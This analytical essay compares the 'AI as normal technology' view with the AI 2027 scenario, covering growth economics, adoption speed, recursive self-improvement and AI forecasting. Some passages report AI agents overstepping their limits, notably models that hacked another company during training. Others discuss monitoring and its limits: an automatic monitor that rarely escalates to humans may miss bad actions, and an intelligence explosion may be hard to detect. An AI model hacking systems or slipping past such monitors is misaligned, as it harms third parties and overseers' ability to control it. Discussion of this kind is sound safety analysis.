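The scenario stops in 2045, when people use AI in half of their working hours. After that, slow diffusion could lead to two different outcomes. Under *delayed transformation*, AI eventually does nearly all the work that people do today, but decades later than *AI 2027* forecasts. Under *bounded change*, AI's effects level off, and the economy is richer but still depends on human work. Both outcomes start with years of modest growth and cautious employers, so someone in 2035 would struggle to tell which one they were heading toward.

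In their joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, with people still directing it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, Narayanan describes a horizon beyond which prediction isn't useful. He thinks people today don't know enough even to imagine what is past it, and he considers a world of companies run entirely by AI to be past it.

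Economists who study long-run growth have been more willing to look that far ahead. Their models can't predict which future will arrive, but they clarify what that depends on.

### Weak links

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide which calculation to run.

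Jones calls such steps "weak links". A restaurant with unlimited free food still can't serve more people than its waiters and tables allow. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies this idea to AI and combines it with Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift towards whatever is hard to produce more efficiently. For example, farming became so productive that food is now a small part of the economy. Growth therefore depends less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

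How much the weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited output in some tasks still leaves total output limited. The formula is simplest when the elasticity is 0.5. If a and b are the shares of total cost that go to two groups of tasks, and A and B are the factors by which their output grows, then:

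growth factor of total output = 1 / (a/A + b/B)

Suppose AI can do half of all tasks, measured by cost, in unlimited amounts, while the people doing the other half work as before. The first term in the formula falls to zero, and total output doubles (1/0.5), just as covering half the distance of a journey instantly would halve the travel time. If AI can do 90% of tasks, output grows tenfold. If it can do all of them, nothing in the formula limits output.

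The next table repeats the calculation for other elasticities, using a general formula from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

| Share of tasks with unlimited output | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software's share of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
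| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, which means that one task can't easily replace another, and assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. Under those assumptions, unlimited free AI for all cognitive work in the US would raise GDP by only about 19%.

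That result depends heavily on the elasticity between tasks, which nobody knows well. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which isn't quite the same thing. If the elasticity between tasks were 0.45, unlimited output in half of all tasks would multiply total output by 1.8, and at 0.87 by about 100. *Comment on Barnett 2025* adds that estimates from small past changes may be a poor guide to enormous ones. Tasks that seem easy to replace today could become bottlenecks once AI had greatly increased output in other tasks.

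The calculation also holds labour in the remaining tasks fixed. If people did all the work at first, and everyone whose tasks AI took over moved to the remaining half, output would rise fourfold instead of doubling. But this assumes that people who switch jobs, such as an accountant who becomes a nurse, are as good at the new work as those already doing it.

### The last few per cent

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, increasing the share of tasks that AI takes over from 90% to 99% raises the limit on output from ten times today's level to a hundred times. The dispute about where slow diffusion leads is therefore mostly about the last tasks that AI would take over. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement over growth to how seriously each side takes weak links.

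Automating all but the last few tasks in an economy raises growth less than one might expect. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while economic growth stayed fairly steady. They call this a "heroic measurement" because they asked ChatGPT's research tool when each task became automated. If the estimate is roughly right, machines can take over most of an economy's tasks without an explosion in growth.

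They then simulated three possible endings.

| What happens to the last tasks | Growth in the long run | Who receives the income |
|---|---|---|
| People always do 3% of tasks | Slows towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve | Almost all goes to workers |
| The human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero | Rises gradually | About 36% goes to owners of capital |
| AI and other machines take over every task | Explodes | All goes to owners of capital |

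The last 3% of tasks therefore determine both how rich the economy becomes and who gets rich. Workers do best in the first case because their work is the only thing still scarce.

Jones and Tonetti find that the three paths look the same for the next 75 years if machines keep improving at their historical rate. Income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. People alive today would find it nearly impossible to learn which ending is coming. This result depends on the assumed rate of improvement. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as those in the computer industry, growth would approach 10% a year by 2040, and full automation would produce an explosion before 2060. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor criticises even the fast case as too slow and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier.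 Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

The middle ending is closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy can grow steadily while workers keep about two-thirds of all income. At 2% of the remaining tasks a year, machines would be doing half of today's human tasks after about 34 years and 90% after about 114. By then, hardly anyone would have a job that exists now, but the economy could still be growing at an ordinary rate.

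Bounded change could still be enormous, and slow diffusion would spread the gain over more years without making it smaller. At 2% growth a year, output takes about 116 years to increase tenfold. If AI brought the same increase in 50 years, growth would average 4.7% a year, and if it took ten years, 26%. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar point, that a one-off gain can cause explosive growth for a while if it arrives quickly enough.

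Slow diffusion might not delay AI's harms as much as its benefits. Jones warns that weak links slow the benefits but may speed up the risks, because someone can do great damage by breaking a single link, such as the financial system. Cotra similarly argues to Narayanan that the most cautious hospitals and law firms determine when AI takes over the last job, but criminals don't have to wait for them.

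### What might always need people

Jones and Tonetti list some work that people seem likely to do for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Whether people will keep doing any of this work permanently depends on why they do it.

Some customers will prefer a person even if a machine is better. This preference seems most durable in professional sport, where spectators pay to see human effort. It is less certain to last in kindergartens, since parents who grew up with AI teachers may feel differently. The preference may protect jobs without limiting the rest of the economy much, because other industries, such as construction, can grow without more footballers.

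Accountability could keep people in other jobs. *GATE* (2025), which models AI's effect on the economy, mentions rules against automating lawyers or judges as a bottleneck that might be added to the model. Such rules last only as long as legislators want them to, and even under them, a judge who relies on AI can sign many more rulings. A country that kept the rules might also fall behind one that dropped them.

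AI can't create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes. Such physical limits are a good argument that change will be bounded, but they don't show that human work will continue, because even a farm that needs land could be fully automated.

People may also invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues cite work by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which this keeps the share of tasks that are automated constant. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that when automation makes a task cheap, people turn to others that are still valuable, and the standard for AGI keeps moving. They conclude that human labour wouldn't become superfluous even if AI did everything people do today. But their conclusion holds only while people are better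 than AI at the new tasks. Strong AGI would remove that advantage, so new tasks could only delay full automation.

Full automation would change how growth works, because machines could do all the work of making more machines. Suppose such an economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its machines to wear each year, and starts with machines worth two and a half years of output. Its stock of machines grows by 3% a year. If each machine becomes twice as productive, the growth rate rises to 11%, and if each becomes four times as productive, it rises to 27%. Growth keeps accelerating as long as the machines keep improving, at least until the economy runs short of energy or materials.

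People might still have jobs even if computers could do all economically valuable work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from that assumption and separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work because the computing power has better uses. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated" for this reason.

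Wages in Restrepo's model approach the value of the computing power it would take to replace the worker. If the computing power needed for a translator's daily work were worth $80 in other uses, a human translator would earn about $80 a day. Workers wouldn't necessarily become poorer, but Restrepo finds that their share of GDP falls towards zero. If wages made up 60% of GDP, and GDP then grew a hundredfold while total wages stayed the same, their share would fall to 0.6%. Most people's living standards would then depend on whether they owned some of the computing power or received money from those who did.

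The survival of many human jobs wouldn't show that AI's effects were bounded. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. This is a stronger claim than Restrepo's, because in his account workers keep their jobs only because replacing them isn't worthwhile. But employment figures alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two claims.

Controlling AI and deciding what it is for, the work that Narayanan and Kapoor most want people to keep, could also remain human because societies insist on it. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, a society that reserved a tenth of all tasks for people could produce at most ten times its present output. That limit is high, so human control might reduce output only slightly for a long time. The temptation to abandon human control would grow as the economy approached the limit, especially if a rival country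 had already abandoned it.

### Is "normal" the right word?

Cotra asked Narayanan about a world in which chief executives run their companies in name only, because any firm that didn't let AI make its decisions would lose to firms that did. He answered, "I think we're definitely headed for that world", though he expected the change to take decades and wasn't sure it was a safety risk. He compared it to internet access, which a company needs to compete today.

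An obvious objection is that nobody would call this normal. An AI system that could make most of a large company's important decisions sounds very close to AGI. The Industrial Revolution isn't much of a precedent, because its machines mostly replaced physical labor and left the thinking to people. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

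Judging from what they have written and said elsewhere, Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that "normal" was never a category. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and they point out that the title isn't "AI as *a* normal technology". They mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

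They would probably add that the chief executive's job would change. Narayanan told Cotra that when AI takes over some tasks, people quickly redefine jobs around what it can't yet do. He also doubts that running a successful company is a fixed skill that AI could master, because success means doing better than competitors, and an AI system that every company has gives none of them an advantage. A chief executive might therefore let AI set prices and concentrate on decisions where its advice gives the company no edge over competitors. As for companies with no human role at all, the guide says that parts of the framework may eventually need revising.

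This answer better supports the claim that change will be gradual than the claim that people will stay in control. A chief executive who must follow AI's advice to stay in business sounds like the rubber stamp that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. Narayanan may have been agreeing only with the milder part of Cotra's question, that companies won't be able to compete without AI's advice. His comparison with the internet fits that reading, and so does his later remark in Seoul that it would be dystopian for AI to hire and fire people.

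Relying on AI for most decisions doesn't prove that AI is close to AGI, either. A company could use separate systems for pricing, hiring and logistics, each good at only one thing. It matters more whether the chief executive can overrule them without ruining the company. AI is still a tool, though an extraordinary one, as long as she can. Otherwise she has lost control of the company, even if every system in it is narrow and took 30 years to arrive.

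## How did the authors of AI 2027 reply?

Scott Alexander, a co-writer of *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in summer 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a post for the AI Futures Project. He disputes six of their claims: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast AI can improve, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can control AI without aligning it, that governments can set aside "speculative" risks, and that distant dangers can wait. The pace of a slow-diffusion future depends mainly on the first two.

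### The boldest users set the pace

Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users of AI, but that the boldest will determine how fast it spreads. Their examples, such as Epic's sepsis alarm, are tools that an institution has to choose, buy and install, which for a hospital means long meetings, connecting the software to its records and training the doctors. But a doctor who wants a chatbot to check a treatment plan can just type the plan in. Alexander, himself a doctor, writes that he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly. He thinks AI spreads so easily because it is general and in some ways humanlike, so a lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal.

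His figures vary in quality. He cites studies in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's site said the first study covered only doctors who already used language models. If so, we can infer little from it about the profession as a whole. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that most tasks are mundane even in dangerous professions, so a high rate of use doesn't mean that people are using AI recklessly. They think it's sensible to ask a chatbot for a second opinion, because even unreliable AI can help people find errors.

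Alexander also gives an example of real recklessness. Shortly before he began writing, an untested update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, but millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned. This shows that a company can release badly tested AI and keep its users, but not that a hospital could do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety slows adoption is about work where mistakes have serious consequences.

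Alexander's example from government is more relevant to serious decisions, but less certain. On the day *AI 2027* appeared, several news outlets reported that AI might have set the Trump administration's tariff rates. The formula made little sense, but four popular AI models suggested it when people asked them how to calculate tariffs. The government denied using AI and would not say who had done the calculation. If the story is true, one person changed a country's trade policy in a single chatbot session, which would barely register in a survey of working hours. He points out that people also spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. This is a fair criticism of using hours to measure AI's importance, though hours are still a reasonable measure of how much AI has changed ordinary work.

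Alexander's more important argument is that his scenario needs only AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI quickly. AI companies face little regulation and are unusually good at using their own products. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies more than a year before the equivalent event in *AI 2027*. Alexander accepts that factories will adopt AI more slowly.

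So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about hospitals, courts and the average office, and events could still follow *AI 2027*. The data on firms and working hours can't settle that part of the dispute. Alexander also has a good reply to their decision to leave out military AI. The American military buys its most advanced AI from civilian companies, so competition with China could discourage the government from regulating those companies.

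But using AI is different from putting it in charge. Another reader said the question for safety is how long AI agents will take to control real processes once suitable agents exist, and noted that people still sign documents in pen and fax them four decades after email arrived. A government employee who drafts letters with a chatbot every day counts towards the 51%, even though the chatbot doesn't control anything.

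### Learning to drive

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has to learn consequential work at the pace of the real world, as self-driving cars did over two decades. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so learning on real roads doesn't have to take decades. He thinks AI took longer because it needs far more data than a person to learn the same thing. He sees no reason why that should remain true, or why AI should stop improving at the human level.

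Alexander applies the same reasoning to knowledge about society. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need experiments on people and organisations, which they think societies will rightly limit. Alexander notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficient it would have to become to learn something useful from them.

A commenter who teaches people to ride motorcycles doubted that data explain everything. To turn right, a rider first has to push the handlebars slightly left, yet students do this without anyone telling them and often don't believe it afterwards. Students may be using skills that evolution gave them, which AI would lack. One answer in the comments was that people carry over a lot from earlier tasks, and that an AI with enough varied experience might do the same.

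A larger gap in Alexander's argument is that learning to do something doesn't prove you can do it safely. An examiner can license a teenager after a short test because millions of earlier drivers have shown what to expect from someone who passes it. A new kind of AI has no such record, so however few examples it learned from, a bank still has to watch it handle many thousands of cases to be confident that serious errors are rare. Some experiments also can't be rushed. AI might prevent many failed trials by choosing better drugs to test, but researchers would still have to wait five years to find out how many patients survive that long.

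Alexander's reply works well against the claim that AI will need decades to learn a job, but less well against the claim that employers, patients and regulators will need years to trust it with that job.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think there may be limits to how fast AI research itself can progress. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but more papers may not mean more progress. They cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more. Most AI researchers have built on the same basic design, the transformer, for most of the past decade. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins.

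Alexander agrees that conformity could slow the field, though he thinks the best measures show it moving very fast. He also agrees that there will be no sudden moment. Progress in *AI 2027* is continuous but extremely steep, and he compares it to the side of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one beside it. Calling progress "gradual" therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about how steep the curve will be.

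### Superintelligence, control and distant risks

Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. Alexander replies with an argument from a half-serious 2017 paper, which uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a person. It may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than you, but a jumbo jet certainly is. A commenter complained that size has only three dimensions and intelligence has many. This dispute seems to matter little, because the definition of strong AGI that the two teams later agreed on doesn't need a single scale.

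On control, Alexander borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, that good passwords will protect you from any attacker except Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, which nothing will stop. Alexander thinks audits and monitoring will work while AI is close to the human level, and that this will give people more time. Against a much more capable system, he would rather make sure that it doesn't want to harm anyone. Intelligence agencies likewise have good computer security but still worry about whether their own staff are loyal.

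According to Anthropic figures for August 2026, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those reached a person. This is the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it evidently doesn't stop a company from using agents on a large scale. But because people read so few of the flagged transcripts, the monitoring depends almost entirely on the automatic checks. The low rate of blocking could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses actions it should block.

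Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That claim now looks too confident. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has more expertise and more reason to prevent this than most companies that will use agents.

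Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if research might show that it is really zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in this category and contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold. Alexander replies that a hidden fact, such as whether a leader already plans an invasion, could also settle the risk of nuclear war. Forecasters on Metaculus also disagree about that risk, with the middle half of their estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 running from 16% to 40%.

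He also recalls the first days of March 2020, when some people extrapolated the spread of Covid-19 and others dismissed the idea of a global pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. The example favors his side, but he uses it only to argue that uncertainty about a danger isn't a reason to act as if the danger were zero. That point is harder to reject because some harms Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to address, such as a loss of social trust, are speculative by their own definition.

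The sixth dispute is about how early to prepare. Alexander guesses that Narayanan and Kapoor expect the next stage in 50 to 100 years, based on their comparison with the start of the Industrial Revolution, though they have never said so. Even if it is that far off, he would start preparing now, since people today wish earlier generations had prescribed fewer antibiotics and built more houses. He describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies, because they support many of the same policies.

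### Narayanan and Kapoor's answer

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that Alexander's reply "mostly talks past us". They did not answer it point by point because they expected to talk past him too. They prefer moderated conversations, where each side can ask what the other means, and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year.

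Their main example of the misunderstanding concerns human ability. Alexander argued that evolution had no reason to make people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor had never claimed otherwise. They were comparing AI with people who use AI, while Alexander was comparing it with people without it.

They are right that he missed this, but comparing AI alone with people who use AI makes their claim hard to refute. When AI improves, the people using it improve too, so AI alone may never outperform them, even if it is doing nearly all the work. The claim clearly fails only where a person adds nothing to what the AI can do alone, as in chess today.

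Narayanan and Kapoor admit they should have been more explicit about self-improvement. They think AI researchers are nowhere near achieving it. They have found more unsolved research problems than they expected, and they suspect the field is unusually bad at finding new approaches. They also think achieving it would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, and AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

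In a footnote, they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, which doesn't fit easily with this. If the outside obstacles would hold whatever AI did to its own design, self-improvement should hardly affect their chances of being right. The footnote suggests they think the obstacles might not hold. That is sensible, but it makes self-improvement more important to their argument than they say it is.

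### Would better AI remove the obstacles?

Alexander's view depends on a chain of four claims:

- AI companies hand more and more of their research to AI, since little stands in their way.
- The research then speeds up so much that progress feeds on itself.
- The resulting systems also become much better at other things, such as learning an unfamiliar job or dealing with officials.
- Those abilities remove the obstacles that keep everyone else from using AI.

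Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the first claim and most of the second without changing their forecast for the economy. They disagree most with the last claim, and their case is more convincing for some obstacles than for others.

Missing data is probably the easiest obstacle for AI to overcome, since a system that learned from a few corrections could pick up an office's unwritten rules. Experiments are harder, because better AI can reduce the number needed and make each one more informative, but can't always make them shorter. Trust is less predictable, since a bank may insist on a long record of safe use, while the people who kept asking Grok questions didn't require one.

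The two views differ most on law. Alexander expects AI companies to use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. That requires AI to be extremely persuasive or its owners to be extremely powerful, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be that persuasive. But officials may also relax the rules without AI persuading them, because they fear falling behind another country. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on AI's power are outside the system and should be, so they are partly arguing that governments ought to preserve those limits, which a government in a hurry might not do.

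The link between better AI research and better AI in general also needs an argument. In *Lab vs. Life*, Newman mentions the suggestion that an AI with superhuman coding ability would have learned to plan and organise its work well enough to improve quickly at other things with little feedback. He finds it plausible but speculative that millions of brilliant AI researchers would transform science, since the world may already have enough Nobel-level scientists to find most of the ideas that are ready to be found.

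### Critics of the question itself

One critic, writing on LessWrong in 2026, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about the speed of adoption, but argues that this speed reflects institutions rather than AI itself. In the critic's view, earlier technologies helped people think, while AI may replace their thinking, which would make it unlike electricity even if the change took fifty years. This is a good objection to using slow adoption as evidence that AI resembles past technologies. But it gives no reason to expect faster change, so it matters more for the outcome of a slow transition than for its length.

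Henry Farrell, a political scientist, thinks the debate has left out most of the social consequences. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, based on a 2025 lecture, he compares language models with markets and bureaucracies. All three take in more information than any person could handle and turn it into something people can use. A market turns scattered knowledge about supply and demand into prices, and a language model turns an enormous collection of human writing into answers. Markets and bureaucracies also changed how people relate to one another, in ways nobody could have predicted from their efficiency.

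Farrell sees mechanisation, electricity, computers and AI as stages of one transformation that has been going on for two centuries. He thinks such technologies take a long time to have their full effect because people fight over who will benefit. This improves on the idea of a "barrier" to adoption, which can obscure the fact that people who resist, such as lawyers defending licensing rules, have something to lose. But Farrell doesn't offer a timetable, and he thinks the social sciences aren't yet ready to explain what AI will change.

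### AI research in 2026

Alexander was right that AI companies would adopt their own technology quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. It runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5.

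Anthropic built the index from its own records, including Slack messages, and outsiders can't yet check it. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor its main measurements. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done, only who does it. If the 26% that Claude leads took no human time and the rest took as long as before, researchers could do at most 1.35 times as much (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, since people still have to supervise.

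Public benchmarks have a similar limitation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives an AI system a published paper's code and data and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is necessary for original research, but it is much easier than choosing which question to study.

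The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures the company considered. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI makes people far more productive, but they still choose the direction. In the third, AI improves itself without them. Anthropic thinks it is on the second path. That sounds like Narayanan and Kapoor's future, except that Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more.

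### Does the feedback loop sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to measure the loop. It starts with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers learn to train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Greater efficiency produces more capable AI, which helps researchers find the next improvement. But good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

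They call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when the company adds no more staff or computing power. That happens if:

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of efficiency on AI's capabilities > 1

The first term is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort. The other two measure how strongly each link passes the improvement on. If any of the three is close to zero, the loop is weak even if the others are large. Automating all AI research would therefore not be enough to cause an explosion.

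Cunningham and colleagues measured AI's capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They calculate from the speed-ups engineers report that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, or about 60% of what the loop needs.

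A hypothetical research team with fixed staff and computing power illustrates the difference. Without AI's help, the team would add the same amount of efficiency every month. Its first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The table shows how many months each later doubling would take if the loop's strength stayed constant.

| Strength of the loop | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
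| 0 (no help from AI) | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 0.6 (the estimate) | 12 | 16 | 21 | 28 |
| 1 (the threshold) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

At 0.6, AI helps a great deal, but each doubling still takes longer than the last. Real progress hasn't slowed like this, because AI companies keep adding resources. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that the loop sustains itself. The test would be whether progress kept accelerating after staff and computing power stopped growing.

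The estimate is rough. It relies on engineers' own reports, and workers are often wrong about how much time AI saves them. It also covers a period in which the effect was growing, so the latest figure may be higher than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that it may be hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance, and that almost all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

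Crossing the threshold might also bring only a short burst of faster progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, efficiency would only double, and the other process would prevent further gains. AI will probably help most with tasks whose results researchers can check easily, such as making a program run faster, and less with designing a new kind of model.

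Slow adoption could also weaken the loop from outside. Customers' payments help AI companies buy more chips, which they use to build better AI that attracts more customers. If hospitals and banks hold back for years, the companies will have less money for the next generation of models. Narayanan and Kapoor rarely make this argument, though it would mean that the obstacles they describe have some effect on AI development inside the laboratory. So far, growing revenue has probably sped up this loop.

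### What nobody has tested

In the model most relevant to the dispute, Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy. AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms while progressing much more slowly at running a clinic, because algorithms are easy to test and good data on running clinics are scarce. The feedback loop requires only the narrow abilities, so in this model *AI 2027* could be right about what happens inside an AI company while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy.

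The evidence from 2026 strongly supports Alexander's claim that AI companies would quickly hand research over to AI. It doesn't yet support the claim that AI progress speeds up further progress, although that may be changing. No acceleration in AI research has clearly happened, so nobody has tested whether one would carry over to most other work. For the same reason, nobody knows whether much more capable AI would overcome the limits set by experiments, law and trust, though Alexander is confident it would and Narayanan and Kapoor are confident it wouldn't.

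Narayanan and Kapoor run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that they want to develop it into a system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They accept that each such moment would test their claims about outside obstacles much more severely. If agents could do nearly all of an insurer's work dependably, Alexander would find it hard to explain a ten-year delay before insurers used them, while a delay of only one year would be hard for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain.

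## Which predictions have events tested?

The pace *AI 2027* gave for 2025 was the only main prediction that had clearly failed by late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions of slow adoption in risky work and few lost jobs have mostly held so far, and most of their other predictions remain undecided. In the table, a prediction counts as failed only if its exact wording has proved false, so one whose reasoning looks weak can still be undecided.

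| Prediction | Made by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events | Narayanan and Kapoor | Undecided, under pressure |
| AI won't meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests | Narayanan and Kapoor | Undecided |
| Most existing benchmarks will probably saturate within a few years | Both teams | Undecided, on course to hold |
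| AI may still fail at simple errands at the end of 2029 | Both teams | Undecided |
| Market forces will do most to keep AI under control | Narayanan and Kapoor | Undecided |
| The pace of progress in 2025 | *AI 2027* | Failed, at about 65% of the predicted pace |

### Forecasting

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought this particularly true of teams, especially those with simple automated tools. They argued that chance decides much of politics, so skilled people are already about as accurate as anyone can be. Scott Alexander usually disagrees with them, but in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* he wrote that he had thought about this prediction longer than any of their others and had found no decisive refutation.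 He considers it a good test case because if AI far surpasses the best people at forecasting, it may also do so at other skills.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, whether a hantavirus outbreak would reach at least five people who hadn't been on a particular ship, and what Brent crude oil would cost. The entrants who stayed closest to the right answer for longest scored the most points. Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that Cup. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent a couple of thousand dollars and less than 150 hours on it,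 and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the spring Cup had 1,130 human entrants alongside the bots, but that only 54 forecasters answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and many of the questions aren't about geopolitics. The human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the AI start-ups, says such wins are closer to exhibition results than to wins in stringent contests.

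Metaculus ran a stricter test in early 2026. Ten of its professional forecasters and ten of the best bots answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus combined each group's answers into a team forecast. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. The bots' team scored 1.25 points below the professionals' team, with a confidence interval from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above, so the test can't show which team is better. In the previous such test, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points behind. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot in 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

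Other evidence of parity comes from ForecastBench, which compares AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the Institute had to extrapolate how well they would do now.

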